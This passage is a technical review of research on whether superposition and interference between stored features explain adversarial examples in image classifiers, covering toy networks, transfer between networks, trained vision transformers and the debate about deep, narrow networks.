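| Accuracy under attack | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
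|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension seem to conflict with the absence of successful attacks. This may be because any change from the original label counts as an error in those figures, even when the perturbation has made a different label correct.

The table also helps answer the objection that more features simply give an attacker more to alter. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while six classes in two dimensions gave 31.0%. The network with more classes was much more robust because it had more dimensions per class. An independent replication in 2026 obtained 70.5% and 50.4% for the same two cases, a smaller difference in the same direction.

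Stevinson and colleagues also derived the most effective perturbation. To push an input from class s to class t, the attacker should change each input feature in proportion to

v · (w_t − w_s),

where v is the direction that represents the input feature, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. For example, let the directions for classes 1 and 2 be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a third class lies halfway between them, at (1, 1)/√2, the product is zero and an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves its evidence alone. If the third class is at (1, −1)/√2, the product is −√2, so the attacker reduces the evidence for a class that seems to have nothing to do with the attack.

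The perturbations that gradient attacks found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score about 0. In a linear network, however, the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so an attack that follows the gradient will find it with or without superposition. The experiments that varied the number of dimensions are therefore better evidence than this similarity that interference makes the attacks succeed.

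### Why the same attack fools two networks

Stevinson and colleagues found that training data can lead different networks to arrange their features similarly. They trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data and tested whether attacks on one network fooled another. If each network arranged its features at random, an attack that exploited the overlaps in one would seldom work on another.

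When the classes' evidence varied independently, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% transferred. In the third dataset, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active at the same time. Networks trained on it learned almost the same arrangement apart from rotation, and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps, and therefore the best attack, unchanged.

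Ilyas and colleagues attributed the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to faint patterns that several networks learn. In the account here, the examples transfer because the networks store features in the same way, and those features need not be faint.

### Interference in trained image classifiers

To see whether interference shapes attacks on real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class logits. They measured which classes an attack raised or lowered, and compared this with the prediction from the overlaps between the class directions. They left out the original and target classes because any successful attack must affect them.

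On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, 0.59 with five dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. ResNet-50s and a third architecture showed the same trend. Some of the correlation follows from the setup, because when ten logits depend on only two numbers, an attack can hardly change one logit without changing the others predictably.

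The effect also appeared without an explicit bottleneck. In ordinary networks with 384 activations before the logits, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, while the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A layer can therefore have less room for features than its number of activations suggests. Even the full number of activations can be smaller than the number of classes. A ResNet-18, for example, computes logits for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations.

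These correlations describe the form of an attack, not its success rate. Another experiment on CIFAR-10 measured the success rate when each colour value could change by up to 2/255.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Unaltered | Corrupted (fog, noise, blur and others) | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

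Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a general effect of low capacity, since accuracy on corrupted pictures rose with the number of dimensions but accuracy under attack barely did. Their results are also evidence against interference between classes as the main cause in these networks. As the layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but the share of correct answers that survived the attack went from about 20% to about 15%. Features in earlier layers may still have interfered with each other, and the experiment did not reduce their superposition.

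Not all networks learned the same arrangement. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 tended to place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. Transformers that started from a network pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures reached close to 100% accuracy and spaced the classes about equally, in an order that varied with the random start. If adversarial examples also transfer between these accurate networks, the arrangement of classes in the last layer is unlikely to be why they transfer.

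### Deep, narrow networks

On the superposition account, narrow layers force more features to share dimensions, and this sharing makes networks vulnerable. A deep, narrow network should therefore also be less robust than a shallow, wide one with the same accuracy and number of weights. Huang and colleagues reported the opposite in 2022. Critics consider this the most important of several objections to the account, but they conclude only that the evidence about superposition moderately favours useful non-robust features as the explanation for adversarial examples.

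Defenders reply that this prediction does not follow from the account. If two networks learn the same features and have the same number of units, they should have similar amounts of superposition, however the units are arranged. Critics answer that a layer has to carry a certain amount of information about the picture, so a thin layer must pack more into each unit.

The two sides can disagree because a deeper network with the same number of weights can have more units in total but fewer in each layer. Four layers of 100 units, with each layer fully connected to one of the same width, have 4 × 100² = 40,000 weights. Sixteen layers of 50 units also have 16 × 50² = 40,000 weights, but 800 units instead of 400. The deep network has more room if each layer needs to store only the features it is working on, but is more crowded if every layer has to pass on all the features that later layers need.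 Robustness alone cannot show which is the case, and depth may affect robustness in other ways too. To find out, researchers would need to estimate the number of features per dimension in each layer of both networks.

A separate criticism is that Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of stored features from the squared size of the weights, even though many networks give the same answers when a layer's weights are multiplied by a constant. This objection does not apply to their toy networks, which use the same matrix to compress and expand the input, so rescaling that matrix would change the output. But the measure would be misleading in an ordinary classifier.

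### How interference differs from faint features and bugs

Suppose a tiny perturbation makes a network label a picture of a cat as "ship". If the perturbation contains a faint pattern that real ships share, the network is using a useful non-robust feature. Even a network with unlimited capacity would have a reason to use that pattern.

With interference, the perturbation slightly changes many features unrelated to ships, such as fur or rounded edges, and their combined effect resembles the feature for "ship". Each of these features may be visible, and may also be robust under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which depends only on the data and the budget. The weakness comes from how the network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature can be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it interferes with others.

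Bugs like those Nakkiran produced by training on wrong labels come from fitting noise in a particular training set. Interference is similar because the perturbation need not contain any evidence of a ship. But more training data should reduce the fitting of noise, whereas interference persists as long as the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Interference can also be similar in separately trained networks, while errors from fitting noise would usually differ from one network to another.

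All three can contribute to the same adversarial example. In the illustration with 100 overlaps, the best attack under a limit on overall size changes the target feature as well as the 100 features that overlap with it. If the target is a faint pattern found on real ships, the perturbation contains real evidence of a ship along with the interference.

The shifted-label experiment suggests that many perturbations do contain such evidence, because new networks trained on them learned to recognise unaltered photographs. Gorton and Lewis propose an explanation based on superposition, in which the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful features. These perturbations would teach a new network about real ships only if it arranged its features in much the same way as the original network. Otherwise it would learn to associate faint fur and rounded edges with the label "ship", which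 would not help it recognise a photograph of a ship. Interference alone is therefore a less convincing explanation of this result than useful non-robust features.

Interference fits better with the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool only one network, because an attack that exploits overlaps specific to one network would fail on others. An attack that exploits fitted noise would fail on others too. Retraining the network with more data or wider layers might distinguish the two explanations. More data should reduce fitted noise, while wider layers should reduce interference only if they do not fill up with additional features.
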